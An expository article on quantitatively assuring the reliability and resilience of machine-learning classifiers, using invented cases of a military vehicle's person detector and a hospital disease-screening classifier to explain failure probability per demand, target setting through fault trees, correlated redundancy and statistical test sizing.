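# Quantitative reliability and resilience assurance for machine learning in defence and healthcare

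## What is being assured, and why numbers are needed

Quantitative assurance of machine learning is the practice of measuring how often a trained component fails, how uncertain that measurement is, and how well the component recovers from adverse conditions. The results serve as evidence for deciding whether to put the component into service. Assurance means confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its safety or performance claims. It becomes quantitative when that evidence includes probabilities and rates as well as documents about how the developers worked. Most of the vocabulary comes from software reliability engineering, which has long been applied to systems such as those that protect nuclear power stations.

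In one invented case, an uncrewed ground vehicle carries supplies along tracks that people also use. A classifier (a program that sorts each input into one of several categories) detects people in its camera images so that the vehicle can stop for them. In a second invented case, a classifier in a hospital screening programme examines one scan per patient and picks out those who should see a specialist about a disease. Both classifiers were built using machine learning. Both will sometimes be wrong even when nothing is broken and nobody is at fault, and in each case somebody has to sign a document accepting that.

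Authorities in both domains want evidence of this kind. Before a US autonomous weapon system enters formal development, a review panel must verify that test plans are in place to establish its reliability under realistic conditions, including possible adversary action. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out this rule and warns that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. In healthcare, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked for practical ways to measure how AI-enabled medical devices perform in real use, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

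Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation. Performance did not hold steady at the level measured before deployment in any of the four, although nobody retrained them or moved their thresholds. The study covers only one organisation and anonymises the systems, so the size of the effect may not carry over elsewhere. Such measurements are still fairly scarce. Faddi, da Mata and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience*, observe that many studies propose ways to make models more robust, but fewer track reliability and resilience over time.

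### How a trained classifier differs from written code

A programmer writes a braking controller from a specification, so a reviewer can check each part of the code against the requirement it implements. If the controller misbehaves, an engineer can usually trace the fault to particular lines. Nobody writes the rule a classifier uses to recognise a person. Developers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, or parameters (a vision model may have hundreds of millions), and feed it labelled examples. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the outputs mostly match the labels. The learned rule consists of those parameters, and the Department of Defense points out that they generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the task.

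One reason for working this way is that nobody can write the full specification. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Thales, the French defence procurement agency and others, illustrates this with the word "pedestrian". The dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. "Person" includes them, but it is defined in turn as "human", and none of these definitions helps an engineer write a test on pixels. The training images supply what the definitions lack, so the white paper treats the dataset as part of the specification, and in some cases as the only specification. If the vehicle's training images contain no one lying in long grass, the specification omits that case, and inspecting the code will not reveal the omission.

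It is also harder to predict which inputs will make a learned model fail. An aircraft behaves smoothly within its performance envelope, apart from a few known exceptions such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. According to the Department of Defense, many learned models have boundaries of acceptable performance scattered throughout the range of inputs, and usually no theory predicts where. Two images that look identical to a person can receive different labels. Correcting such errors means retraining the model rather than fixing a line of code, and retraining can cause errors in cases the model used to handle correctly.

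An inspector could confirm that the program running a network does its arithmetic correctly, and that the developers followed their plan, cleaned the data and checked the labels twice. Process standards for conventional software rely on this kind of evidence. It is useful, because sloppy work does produce bad models, but it doesn't measure how often a model will fail. If two detectors were built with the same code and procedure but different training images, one could miss one person in fifty and the other one in five thousand, and the inspector's file would look much the same for both. Some error also remains when everyone has done everything right. A training set is only a sample of the possible inputs, so the function that fits it best is generally not the one that would perform best in the world.

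Delseny and colleagues attribute the mismatch to randomness. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers random and systematic errors in hardware but only systematic errors in software, and they argue that machine learning suffers from both. "Random" needs some care here, because a frozen classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image every time. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) seems to explain the randomness better, as uncertainty about which inputs trigger failures and which inputs will arrive in use. This explanation also holds for ordinary software. The probability of failure depends on both the component and its use, so examining the component alone cannot establish it.

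Counting defects does not measure reliability either, because some defects cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, whereas removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

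Even when developers have done their best, the frequency of misses matters because it determines what to do next. Suppose the vehicle's owners could tolerate one missed person in 100,000 encounters, and the detector misses one in 100. More rigorous development paperwork would not close that gap, and the vehicle needs an independent safeguard, such as a laser scanner that stops it before any obstacle. If the detector's miss rate is close to the tolerable rate, learned errors and ordinary engineering mistakes both matter, and their combined rate must stay within the limit. If the miss rate is far below the limit, engineering mistakes are the larger problem, and existing standards address them. Delseny and colleagues distinguish these three cases, and nobody can tell which one applies without an estimate of the miss rate.

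*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that hardware safety techniques do not apply to machine-learning models. Measures such as mean time between failures assume parts with clear functions and well-understood failure rates, and focusing on parts misses failures that emerge only in the whole system. The Department of Defense adds that software does not wear out and that errors in model outputs will need new reliability metrics. These are good reasons not to look up a neural network's lifetime in a handbook, but they are much weaker objections to estimating a probability of failure per use. That estimate does not assume wear or require a theory of how the part fails. It requires only a way to sample real use and a way to recognise a failure, though neither is easy. The objection about whole systems still applies, because a failure probability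 for the person detector does not cover hazards that nobody thought to count, such as drivers cutting in front of the vehicle because they have learned that it always stops.

### Reliability and its neighbours

A *demand* is one occasion on which the component must give a correct answer, such as one encounter with a person or one patient. Someone who stands near the track for ten seconds appears in 300 frames at 30 frames a second. These frames are nearly identical, so counting each as a separate trial would inflate the evidence. A miss in one frame also does no harm if the component detects the person in the next frame in time. False alarms can happen when there is no encounter to count, such as when a vehicle stops for a bush, so a rate per hour of driving would suit them better. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes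 a similar distinction between software that acts only when a demand arrives and software that continuously controls a process.

The *operational profile* is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system will meet in use. It goes further than the *operating domain*, the stated range of conditions for which the system is designed, because it attaches frequencies: "day and dusk" describes a domain, "95% day and 5% dusk" a very crude profile. With a profile in hand, the *failure probability per demand* is

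$$p = \sum_x F(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)$$

where Op(x) is the probability that the next input is x, and F(x) is 1 if the component handles x wrongly and 0 if it does not. In words, p adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the component gets wrong. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, use the same quantity for classifiers, with an integral in place of the sum, and call it the probability of misclassification per random input.

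*Reliability* is the probability that a system does what its users require under stated conditions, for a stated number of demands or length of time. If demands are independent and each has the same probability p of failure, the reliability over n demands is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a detector that misses one person in a thousand has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand encounters without a miss.

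*Safety* is freedom from intolerable harm. It differs from reliability because many failures are harmless and some are terrible. In an example from Dong and colleagues, labelling a red traffic light green is a safety problem, while labelling a green one red only causes delay. A screening classifier that sends far too many healthy people to a specialist is unreliable, but it may do less harm than one that makes fewer mistakes but makes them all on sick people.

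*Robustness* is how far outputs stay correct when inputs are perturbed or fall outside the intended design. Many researchers measure only whether the output stays the same under small changes to the input. By that measure, a classifier that answers "dog" to every picture is perfectly robust but, as Dong and colleagues remark, useless. They count stability as evidence for reliability only where the stable answer is the true one. Conversely, a detector that would fail on many slightly altered images can still be reliable on a profile in which such images almost never occur. An opponent can change that profile, for example by printing a pattern on a jacket that makes the detector fail.

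*Resilience* describes how far performance falls under a disruption, and how fast and fully it recovers. Delseny and colleagues use a slightly different definition, the ability to keep operating while an error or fault has occurred. They place resilience beyond the limits of robustness, where the component has failed and the rest of the system must cope. Suppose mud blinds the vehicle's camera on one journey in ten thousand, and the detector then finds nobody until a mechanic cleans the lens. The system may meet a demanding reliability target over all journeys, but it never recovers by itself. Another vehicle might lose its picture every hour but regain it within a second.

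### Why test accuracy is not reliability

Developers nearly always report accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model labels correctly. Suppose the person detector errs on 1% of demands by day and on 10% at dusk, and that 95% of the test demands come from daytime. The error rate on the test is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%,

so the developers can report an accuracy of 98.55%. The unit that receives the vehicle drives half its journeys at dusk. In its hands the error rate is

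0.50 × 1% + 0.50 × 10% = 5.5%,

nearly four times as high, with the same model and no new fault. Real models show the same effect. Zhao cites a language model that scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another, so that merely changing the assumed mix of the two tasks changed its inferred reliability substantially. (Those mixes were illustrative, not measurements of real use.)

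The difference between the test mix and the mix in use is an example of *distribution shift*, in which the inputs met in use differ from those on which the model was trained or tested. This case is mild because anyone who knows the new mix can redo the calculation, provided the test contained enough dusk images to estimate the 10% reliably. If the test contained no fog, there is no result for fog to reweight. In medicine, the shift can lie in a hospital's routine, where it is easy to miss. Kopanitsa describes a pneumonia detector that did well in internal validation but performed very differently from one hospital to another, because it had learned features peculiar to particular hospitals.

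Accuracy can also understate how well a model would do in ordinary use, as happens when developers looking for weaknesses deliberately fill a test set with hard cases. Zhao distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to support a decision about acceptance. A benchmark score can contribute to a reliability claim only if there is a justified link between how the benchmark's items were selected and the operational profile.

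Accuracy gives every error the same weight. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that reports "healthy" for everyone is 99% accurate but misses every case.

The Department of Defense adds an objection that applies to any average, not only to accuracy. Standard experimental designs test a system at chosen points and interpolate between them, which assumes that behaviour changes smoothly. Learned models often break that assumption, so the guidebook recommends examining worst-case performance separately. Random sampling from the operational profile does not require smoothness, because the proportion of failures approaches p as the sample grows, however the failures are scattered. But p is still an average, and it can be small even if the system fails on every input of some rare kind.

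### What a quantitative claim must state

One failure in 100 independent demands and 100 failures in 10,000 both give an estimated failure probability of 1%, but the larger test gives a more precise estimate. The usual way to express this difference is an *upper confidence bound*. It is computed from the test results by a procedure that gives a value above the true failure probability in a stated share of repetitions, such as 95%. The 95% bound is about 4.7% for the small test and about 1.2% for the large one. The 95% describes how often the procedure succeeds over many repetitions, not the chance that this particular detector is good enough.

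A claim that others can check has six parts. Zhao's example, for a customer-support service, specifies the users, the unit (one billing conversation), the failures that count (those above a set severity), the limit (2.5%), the confidence level (95%) and the version of the service. For the two invented cases, the parts might look like this, with numbers that are also invented.

| Part | Person detector | Disease screening |
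|---|---|---|
| Event | No detection in time for the vehicle to stop | No referral, although later examination confirms the disease |
| Demand | One encounter with a person on or beside the track | One patient who has the disease |
| Conditions | Unpaved tracks, up to 15 km/h, half day and half dusk, no fog | Adults aged 50 to 70 in the programme's clinics, two named scanner types |
| Bound | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 8 in 100 |
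| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Version | Fixed model, threshold, camera and image processing | Fixed model, threshold and image processing |

The number is hard to use if any row is left out. Without the conditions, the vehicle's developers could quote the 1.45% to a unit that will experience 5.5%. If the demand for the screening classifier were "one patient" and the event "a wrong answer", a program that calls everyone healthy would pass because it is wrong only 1% of the time, whereas under the table's wording it fails every time. Counting events also requires someone to find out the truth, which may take a second camera for the vehicle and months of follow-up for the disease.

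The version row needs more than a model number, because a new threshold or a different image compression method can change the answers even if the parameters stay the same. Freezing the version is also not enough to protect the claim. In Kopanitsa's four systems, the models stayed the same, and the changes most strongly associated with worse performance were in which inputs were available and how late they arrived. A hospital that switches to a new image archive may have to review the conditions row, even if the classifier has not changed.

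## Setting the target: from harm to a failure probability

The people who accept a vehicle care whether it runs somebody over, and they care about missed detections only because those can lead to it. A bound on the classifier's failure probability, such as "below 1 in 1,000", is therefore derived by first setting how often the whole vehicle may hurt someone, and then how much of that harm the classifier may cause. Dong and colleagues set out a procedure for this that combines two long-established safety analysis techniques, and they tried it on a simulated underwater inspection vehicle.

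### From a wrong answer to an accident

The procedure begins with the properties the system must keep, such as "the vehicle never touches a person". A team from several disciplines then carries out a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. The team goes through the system's parts and data flows one at a time and applies a list of guide words to each, looking for ways it could depart from what the designers intended.

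In the flow of data from the person detector to the software that plans the vehicle's path, "no value" might mean that the detector has crashed. "Too late" might mean that a correct detection arrives when the vehicle can no longer stop. "Wrong value" covers misclassification, where the detector reports a clear track when someone is standing on it. For each departure, the team writes down causes, consequences and possible remedies. A remedy can create new hazards (a vehicle that brakes hard may be hit from behind), so the team repeats the analysis.

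One departure can have several causes and several consequences, so these notes can't be converted directly into a calculation. Analysts first connect each cause to its consequence through a chain of events. In the vehicle's case, the detector classifies a kneeling person as a bush, the planner keeps the vehicle on its path, the emergency brake does not stop the vehicle, and the vehicle hits the person.

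The analyst then combines chains that end in the same accident into a *fault tree*, a diagram of logic gates that shows how component failures, at the bottom, combine to cause the accident at the top. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, while an OR gate requires at least one. Given the probabilities of the component failures, the analyst can calculate the probability of the accident. The analyst can also start with a tolerable probability for the accident and try different ways of dividing it among the components. Dong and colleagues expect this to take several rounds, because the detector may need retraining to meet its share, or another component may have to improve instead. They also warn that the team's knowledge and data limit the quality of the analysis.

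### How much harm is tolerable

Someone has to choose the target failure probability at the top of a fault tree, because it can't be derived from the tree itself. Regulators in different countries and industries have used different rules for choosing it, most of which compare the new system with something else. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough, lists several of these rules. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the data behind them, and Dong and colleagues add the rule for US medical devices.

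| Rule | What it demands | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Reduce the risk until further reduction would take unreasonable cost or effort | Cost and effect of each further safety measure |
| Globally at least equivalent (GALE, or GAMAB in French) | At least the safety of comparable existing systems | Accident statistics or accepted targets for those systems |
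| Substantial equivalence | Equivalence to a device already on the market | A suitable marketed device and comparable results for both |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | No significant added risk for the group with the lowest natural death rate | Natural death rates for each group in the population |
| Positive risk balance | Less harm than human operators cause | Human accident or error rates in the same conditions |

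ALARP comes from UK law. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe the usual scheme in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. It divides risks into three regions: unacceptable, broadly acceptable, and, between them, tolerable only if the risk is ALARP. The three regions go back to a 1992 document on nuclear power stations, according to *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* by HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator.

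In the middle region, an owner may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is out of proportion to its benefit. IGEM, the professional body for gas engineers, describes a common practice in which the cost-to-benefit ratio needed to justify refusal falls from 10 at the maximum tolerable risk to 2 at the edge of the broadly acceptable region. Suppose a second camera costs £40,000 and prevents harm valued at £10,000. An owner near the maximum tolerable risk would have to fit it, while an owner near the broadly acceptable region could decline. ALARP therefore sets a numerical limit for the fault tree, but a vehicle that meets it can still fail the test if a cheap sensor would halve the risk.

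GALE, which French law requires for railways, is easier to turn into a number if a comparable system exists and someone has recorded its accidents. It also carries over any faults in the old system. Substantial equivalence, the US Food and Drug Administration's rule, has the same weakness, because a new screening classifier could meet it by matching a marketed device that misses many cases. MEM avoids this by taking natural deaths as its reference, but its target depends on how large an increase counts as "significant".

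Dong and colleagues consider average human performance a promising benchmark for many systems with learned components. The benchmark also has political backing, since a German ethics commission has demanded that automated driving cause less harm than human driving. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) try to turn that demand into a figure. In 2019, 3,046 people died on German roads, or about one per 250 million kilometres. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that people would want automated cars to be 10 to 100 times safer than that. Even the hundredfold cut would leave about 30 deaths a year, compared with about 4 from lightning. They then assign perception errors between a tenth and a half of the remaining risk, to allow for other causes, which gives a perception target between one death per 5 billion kilometres and one per 250 billion.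 They admit that they have no deep justification for either factor and ask for a public debate about both. That seems right, because the target varies fiftyfold depending on the values chosen.

The choice of event matters about as much, because "human performance" can mean the rate of accidents or the rate of deaths. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) puts the average German driver's accident rate at about one per 100,000 hours. At 50 km/h, one death per 250 million kilometres is one per 5 million hours.

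Germany's motorways had only 1.1 deaths per billion kilometres, so an automated car that drove only on motorways and matched the national average would kill nearly four times as many people per kilometre as the human drivers around it. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN Regulation 157 on automated driving takes human driving as its baseline without tying that baseline to the vehicle's own operating domain. The corresponding EU regulation does tie the baseline to that domain.

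Outside road traffic, data on human performance may not exist. Dong and colleagues wanted to compare their underwater vehicle with human divers and remote operators, but found that a lack of historical data could prevent it. An army probably knows how many people its trucks have hit but probably not how many encounters its drivers handled safely, and it needs both counts to calculate a failure rate per demand. Hospitals can measure human performance more easily because doctors can read the same scans as the classifier. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) raises the separate problem that automated vehicles may drive differently from people and get into situations that human records do not represent.

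All of these rules still require judgement. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) treats "safe enough" as an argument as well as a number, and that argument should include the reasons for choosing one benchmark over another.

### The detector's share

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army decides that at most 1 mission in 10,000 may end with the vehicle striking a person. Each mission has 20 encounters. The vehicle also has a separate emergency brake, triggered by its own laser scanner, which fails once in 1,000 demands. In any one encounter, a strike requires the detector to miss the person AND the brake to fail. A mission goes wrong if this happens in the first encounter OR any later one. If misses and brake failures are independent, the detector's failure probability per demand, p, must satisfy

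$$20 \times p \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \le \frac{1}{10{,}000}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le \frac{5}{1{,}000}.$$

This calculation gives the whole allowance to one path through the fault tree, which makes the detector's limit look easy to meet. Some of the allowance has to cover worn tyres, steering faults and people who step out too late for any vehicle to stop. If the army used the fractions that Gottschalk and colleagues suggest for cars, the detector's limit would fall to between 5 and 25 in 10,000.

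Dependence does far more damage. Suppose that 10% of misses happen in circumstances that also defeat the brake. Someone lying in a dip, for example, may be hard to recognise in the image and also lie below the laser beam. With the full allowance restored, the condition becomes

$$20 \times p \times \frac{1}{10} \le \frac{1}{10{,}000}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \le \frac{5}{100{,}000}.$$

The target is now a hundred times stricter, although the brake still fails only once in 1,000 demands overall. A detector that misses 1 person in 1,000 would meet the target calculated by assuming independence but fail this one by a factor of 20. It would be acceptable only if the brake worked in at least 99.5% of the encounters that the detector misses.

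A low correlation between misses and brake failures offers little reassurance, because the fault tree requires the brake's failure rate *given a miss*. At the stricter target, the correlation across all encounters is only about 0.02, which most people would take to mean that the two are practically unrelated. The coefficient is small because brake failures are much more common than misses and most of them happen when the detector has seen the person.

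Adding the chances over 20 encounters is much safer than multiplying them, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can never exceed the sum of their separate chances, even if the events are related. When two events are related, the chance that both happen can greatly exceed the product of their separate chances.

### Redundant and chained models

A second detector is a tempting way to meet a strict target. If two detectors fail independently and the pair may miss 1 person in 10,000, each of them may miss 1 in 100. In general, the probability that both fail is

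$$P(\text{both}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are their failure probabilities and ρ is the correlation between their failures. Gottschalk and colleagues measured this correlation for neural networks on small research datasets, such as images of handwritten characters. Even networks with different training data, designs and starting values had a correlation close to 0.60. With that value, two detectors that each miss 1 person in 100 will both miss about 60 in 10,000. To bring the pair down to 1 in 10,000, each would have to miss only about 1 in 6,000, so the second detector relaxes the target by less than a factor of two.

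These were toy problems, and the 0.60 figure may not hold for the rare failures of a good detector. A training objective could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Showing each network a different view of the same object reduced the correlation more efficiently, but not enough to cut the amount of test data needed by as much as independence would.

Nafreen, Bhattacharya and Fiondella, in *Architecture-based Software Reliability incorporating Fault Tolerant Machine Learning*, tested a majority vote among three different kinds of classifier that judged from simulated engine data whether an engine needed maintenance. The classifiers were part of a loop with decision and execution components of fixed reliability. The system's reliability was 73.95% with the best classifier alone, 69.90% with the second best, 66.39% with the worst and 68.48% with the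 vote. (The paper's text ranks the vote second, but its figures put it third.) The researchers also predicted the vote's reliability from the three accuracies and the correlation between each pair of classifiers. The prediction errors ranged from about −0.09 to 0.11, which may be small enough for comparing early designs but is far too large for checking a target of 5 in 100,000.

Two copies of the same model are a particularly poor form of redundancy. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 6,000 tasks to a pair of software agents that ran the same language model, one handing its work to the other. The agents failed on 39.4% and 37.2% of the tasks. If their failures were independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. On 90% of the tasks where either agent failed, both did. Bad work from the first agent could explain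 some of this, but the same pattern appeared when agents worked side by side without seeing each other's output. Giving one agent a different model weakened the association but did not remove it, and choosing a different vendor as well made no consistent further difference.

This is a preprint by independent researchers about language-model agents that fail more than a third of the time, so its percentages are weak evidence about a person detector. But its explanation, that copies of a model share its blind spots, probably applies to a vehicle that runs one detector on two cameras, and perhaps also to a hospital where the scans that the classifier gets wrong are the ones that doctors find hard. To allocate a target properly, engineers need to test the second barrier on cases that the first one misses. A good detector misses few cases, so they may have to stage them.

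Chains behave differently. Suppose one model cleans up the image, another detects people and a third tracks them, and all three must be right. If stage i errs with probability eᵢ, the reliability R of the chain satisfies

$$1 - \sum_i e_i \;\le\; R \;\le\; 1 - \max_i e_i .$$

*Odds Law* (2026) proves this without assuming independence. If each of the three stages errs once in 1,000 demands, the chain fails at most 3 times in 1,000, and multiplying the reliabilities gives almost the same answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that when two stages tend to fail together, the product understates the chain's reliability. Each stage's error rate must be measured on the inputs it receives inside the chain, because a tracker tested on perfect detections may do much worse on real ones.

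The lower limit soon becomes useless as the stages get weaker. Four stages that are each right 75% of the time have a guaranteed joint reliability of zero, although independence would give 32%. Bhardwaj and colleagues offer a way to certify a value in between. Four stages can succeed or fail in 16 patterns. Their method considers every probability distribution over those patterns that agrees with the test data, within confidence limits, and takes the lowest resulting chance that all four succeed. The data are each stage's success rate and how often groups of stages succeed together. The method assumes that the missions are independent but makes no assumptions about the stages.

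In 717 missions with four agents, all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. The certified minimum was 24.6% using results for single agents and pairs, and 41.2% after adding groups of three. Counting the missions in which all four succeeded would give a 95% lower bound of about 50%, so the method is worth using mainly when engineers can test parts of a chain together but not the whole. The method is still safer than fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence. In a simulation that Bhardwaj and colleagues designed to expose the weakness of such a model, its nominal 95% lower bound held in 36% of runs with 250 missions but only 1% of runs with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

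### A missed person and a false stop

The target of 5 in 1,000 applies only to missed people. A false stop wastes time and may expose the vehicle to attack, so it needs its own target, perhaps one false stop in ten hours of driving. Both targets have to be met at the same detection threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the detector report a person on weaker evidence, which reduces misses but increases false stops. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) criticises the common assumption that every misclassification affects safety equally, and proposes measuring how much safety a monitor adds, what hazards remain and how much the monitor reduces availability. Availability has to be measured because a monitor that always kept the vehicle parked would score very well on safety alone.

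The same problem arises in screening. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patients have the disease, and the classifier misses 8% of those and wrongly refers 5% of the healthy. It makes 8 misses and 495 unnecessary referrals, a total error rate of 5.03%. Halving the misses would lower that rate only to 4.99%, so a target for total errors would give developers almost no reason to reduce misses.

Errors of the same kind can differ in severity as well. *When and How Severely* (2026), which studies how sensor noise affects a model that plans a car's path, points out that two disturbances can cause the same average error while one produces mostly mild deviations and the other mostly severe ones. It therefore accepts a driving scenario only if the noise stays below a limit for that scenario and the share of severe outcomes stays within a separate budget. For the system as a whole, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based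 Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) combines frequency and severity by adding up, over all scenarios,

$$\text{risk} = \sum_s \text{exposure}(s) \times P(\text{crash in } s) \times \text{harm}(s).$$

A sum like this can be acceptable overall even when the risk in one scenario is too high. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 1,000 by day and 9 in 1,000 at dusk. If half the encounters are at dusk, the average is the permitted 5 in 1,000. But a mission entirely at dusk would have a 1.8 in 10,000 chance of striking someone, nearly twice the tolerable level, even with an independent brake. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers working under ISO 21448 break an overall criterion down into targets for each class of scenario, which would reveal the higher risk at dusk. *Uncertainty Evaluation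 to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) reviewed earlier work on such targets, however, and found none that examined whether a target met under one condition is also met under another.

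## Testing: how much evidence supports which claim

The army's calculation gave the test team two possible limits for the person detector: 5 misses in 1,000 encounters if misses and brake failures are unrelated, and 5 in 100,000 if the brake also fails in a tenth of the misses. *Statistical testing* checks such a limit by running the detector on demands sampled from the operational profile and counting the failures. It does not favour hard cases the way fault-finding tests do.

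### From a sample to a bound

The team first draws encounters at random from the profile. If half of the real journeys take place at dusk, about half of the sampled encounters should too, and people who kneel, carry loads or walk in groups should appear about as often as they do on real journeys. Before anyone runs the detector, the team writes down the pass rule, which sets the number of encounters, the events that count as failures, the number of failures allowed and the confidence level.

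A team that defines failure only after seeing the results can choose a definition that makes its system look good. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested control programs for simulated robots and counted a run as a failure if the program either missed its goal or broke a safety limit. One program for a simulated car never missed its goal but broke the safety limit in 19.5% of runs, so it would have had a perfect score if only missed goals had counted as failures.

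Someone then has to establish the right answer for each encounter without relying on the detector. Video from a second camera may reveal a missed person. An unnecessary stop is harder to identify, because braking changes what happens next, and a safe outcome does not prove that the vehicle needed to brake. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe how assessors can use logged data to reconstruct what would have happened without the stop. They warn that the answer depends on the model used.

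Finally, the team counts the failures and computes an upper confidence bound. The calculation is simplest when there are none. If the detector's true failure probability is p, it has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting through n independent encounters without a miss. The team wants a detector at the limit to have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. Writing α for that 5%,

$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

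The team needs 598 encounters without a miss for p = 0.005, and about 59,900 for p = 0.00005. When p is small, n ≈ 3/p, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

Tests of this kind need a large sample when the limit is strict. Dong and colleagues suggest that tests on images need large samples because the space of possible images is so large, but that seems wrong, since the formula has no term for the size of the input space. The size of the space does mean that nobody can write down the operational profile in terms of pixels, so the team has to sample real encounters.

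If the detector does miss someone, the team can still compute an exact bound. With k failures in n demands, the bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of exactly α. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound and compute it as a quantile of the Beta distribution:

$$p_U = \text{Beta}^{-1}(1-\alpha;\; k+1,\; n-k).$$

A team can use the same formula before the test to decide how many misses to allow. The last column of the table gives the chance that a good detector, one that misses 1 person in 1,000, passes the test for the looser limit.

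| Misses allowed | Encounters needed, limit 0.005 | Encounters needed, limit 0.00005 | Chance that the good detector passes at 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 59,900 | 55% |
| 1 | 947 | 94,900 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 125,900 | 87% |
| 5 | 2,100 | 210,300 | 98% |

The zero-failure test is the smallest, but this detector fails it nearly half the time despite being five times better than required. The larger tests make that less likely without making it easier for a bad detector to pass, because the chance of passing at the limit stays at about 5% in every row.

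The upper bound can also exceed the limit when the observed failure rate is below it. GS and colleagues set a limit of 5% and ran each program 10,000 times under each set of conditions. One program for the simulated car failed in 4.60% of its runs, but the upper bound was 5.10%, so they rejected it. Systems with failure rates close to the limit need the most runs. At 90% confidence and a 5% limit, 45 runs are enough if none fails, whereas a system that fails 100 times needs 2,275 runs.

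The screening classifier has a much looser limit of 8 missed cases in 100, and testing it on 36 patients with the disease would be enough if it caught every one. If 1% of the people screened have the disease, the hospital has to screen about 3,600 people to find those 36. A classifier that misses 4 cases in 100, half the permitted rate, would have only a 23% chance of passing such a small test.

### Hoeffding's inequality and a proposed certificate

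Some researchers use a more general bound called Hoeffding's inequality. It works for the average of any independent measurements that lie between 0 and 1, and for failure counts it gives

$$p_U = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

With no misses and a limit of 0.005, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 59,900 encounters, a hundred times as many as the exact method. For the stricter limit, it requires about 599 million. It requires more because it must also hold for measurements that vary as widely as the range allows, while rare failures vary very little. As the limit p shrinks, the exact requirement grows in proportion to 1/p and Hoeffding's in proportion to 1/p².

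The inequality is still useful for scores that are not simply right or wrong, though the bounds it gives can be very weak. GS and colleagues used it for the average reward a program earned. In one test, the average over 10,000 runs was about 26, but the guaranteed minimum was about −274 because the possible rewards covered such a wide range. For counting missed people, there is no reason to prefer the inequality to the exact bound.

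Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, nevertheless build a safety certificate on it. They object that laws such as the EU AI Act require developers to show that high-risk systems are safe but set neither an acceptable failure rate nor a method of measuring it. In their scheme, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances, such as glare or sensor noise, that the system must withstand. For each correctly classified image in a sample, the developer estimates how often a random disturbance would change the system's answer, then averages the estimates and adds Hoeffding's margin. The system passes if the total does not exceed the authority's limit.

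It is sensible to make the authority choose the limit before the developer measures anything. Levy and Perl's example is a pedestrian detector for automatic braking, with a limit of one failure in a billion hours and 99% confidence. They present it as a proof of concept and report no measurements. They point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the sample size in advance, but a probability of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73 years to test at a billion images a second. The units also do not match, because the limit applies to an hour of driving and the method estimates a probability per image.

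The method also starts only from images that the detector classifies correctly, so a detector that missed one person in ten in clear conditions could still pass if disturbances rarely changed its correct answers. The certificate would cover sensitivity to disturbances, which is only part of the failure probability per demand.

### Adding earlier beliefs

Unlike a confidence bound, Bayesian inference gives the probability that this particular detector meets its limit. It needs a *prior*, a probability distribution describing what the assessor believed about p before the test, which the assessor updates with the test results. If the assessor starts by considering every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, 597 encounters without a miss give a 95% probability that p is below 0.005, almost the same requirement as before.

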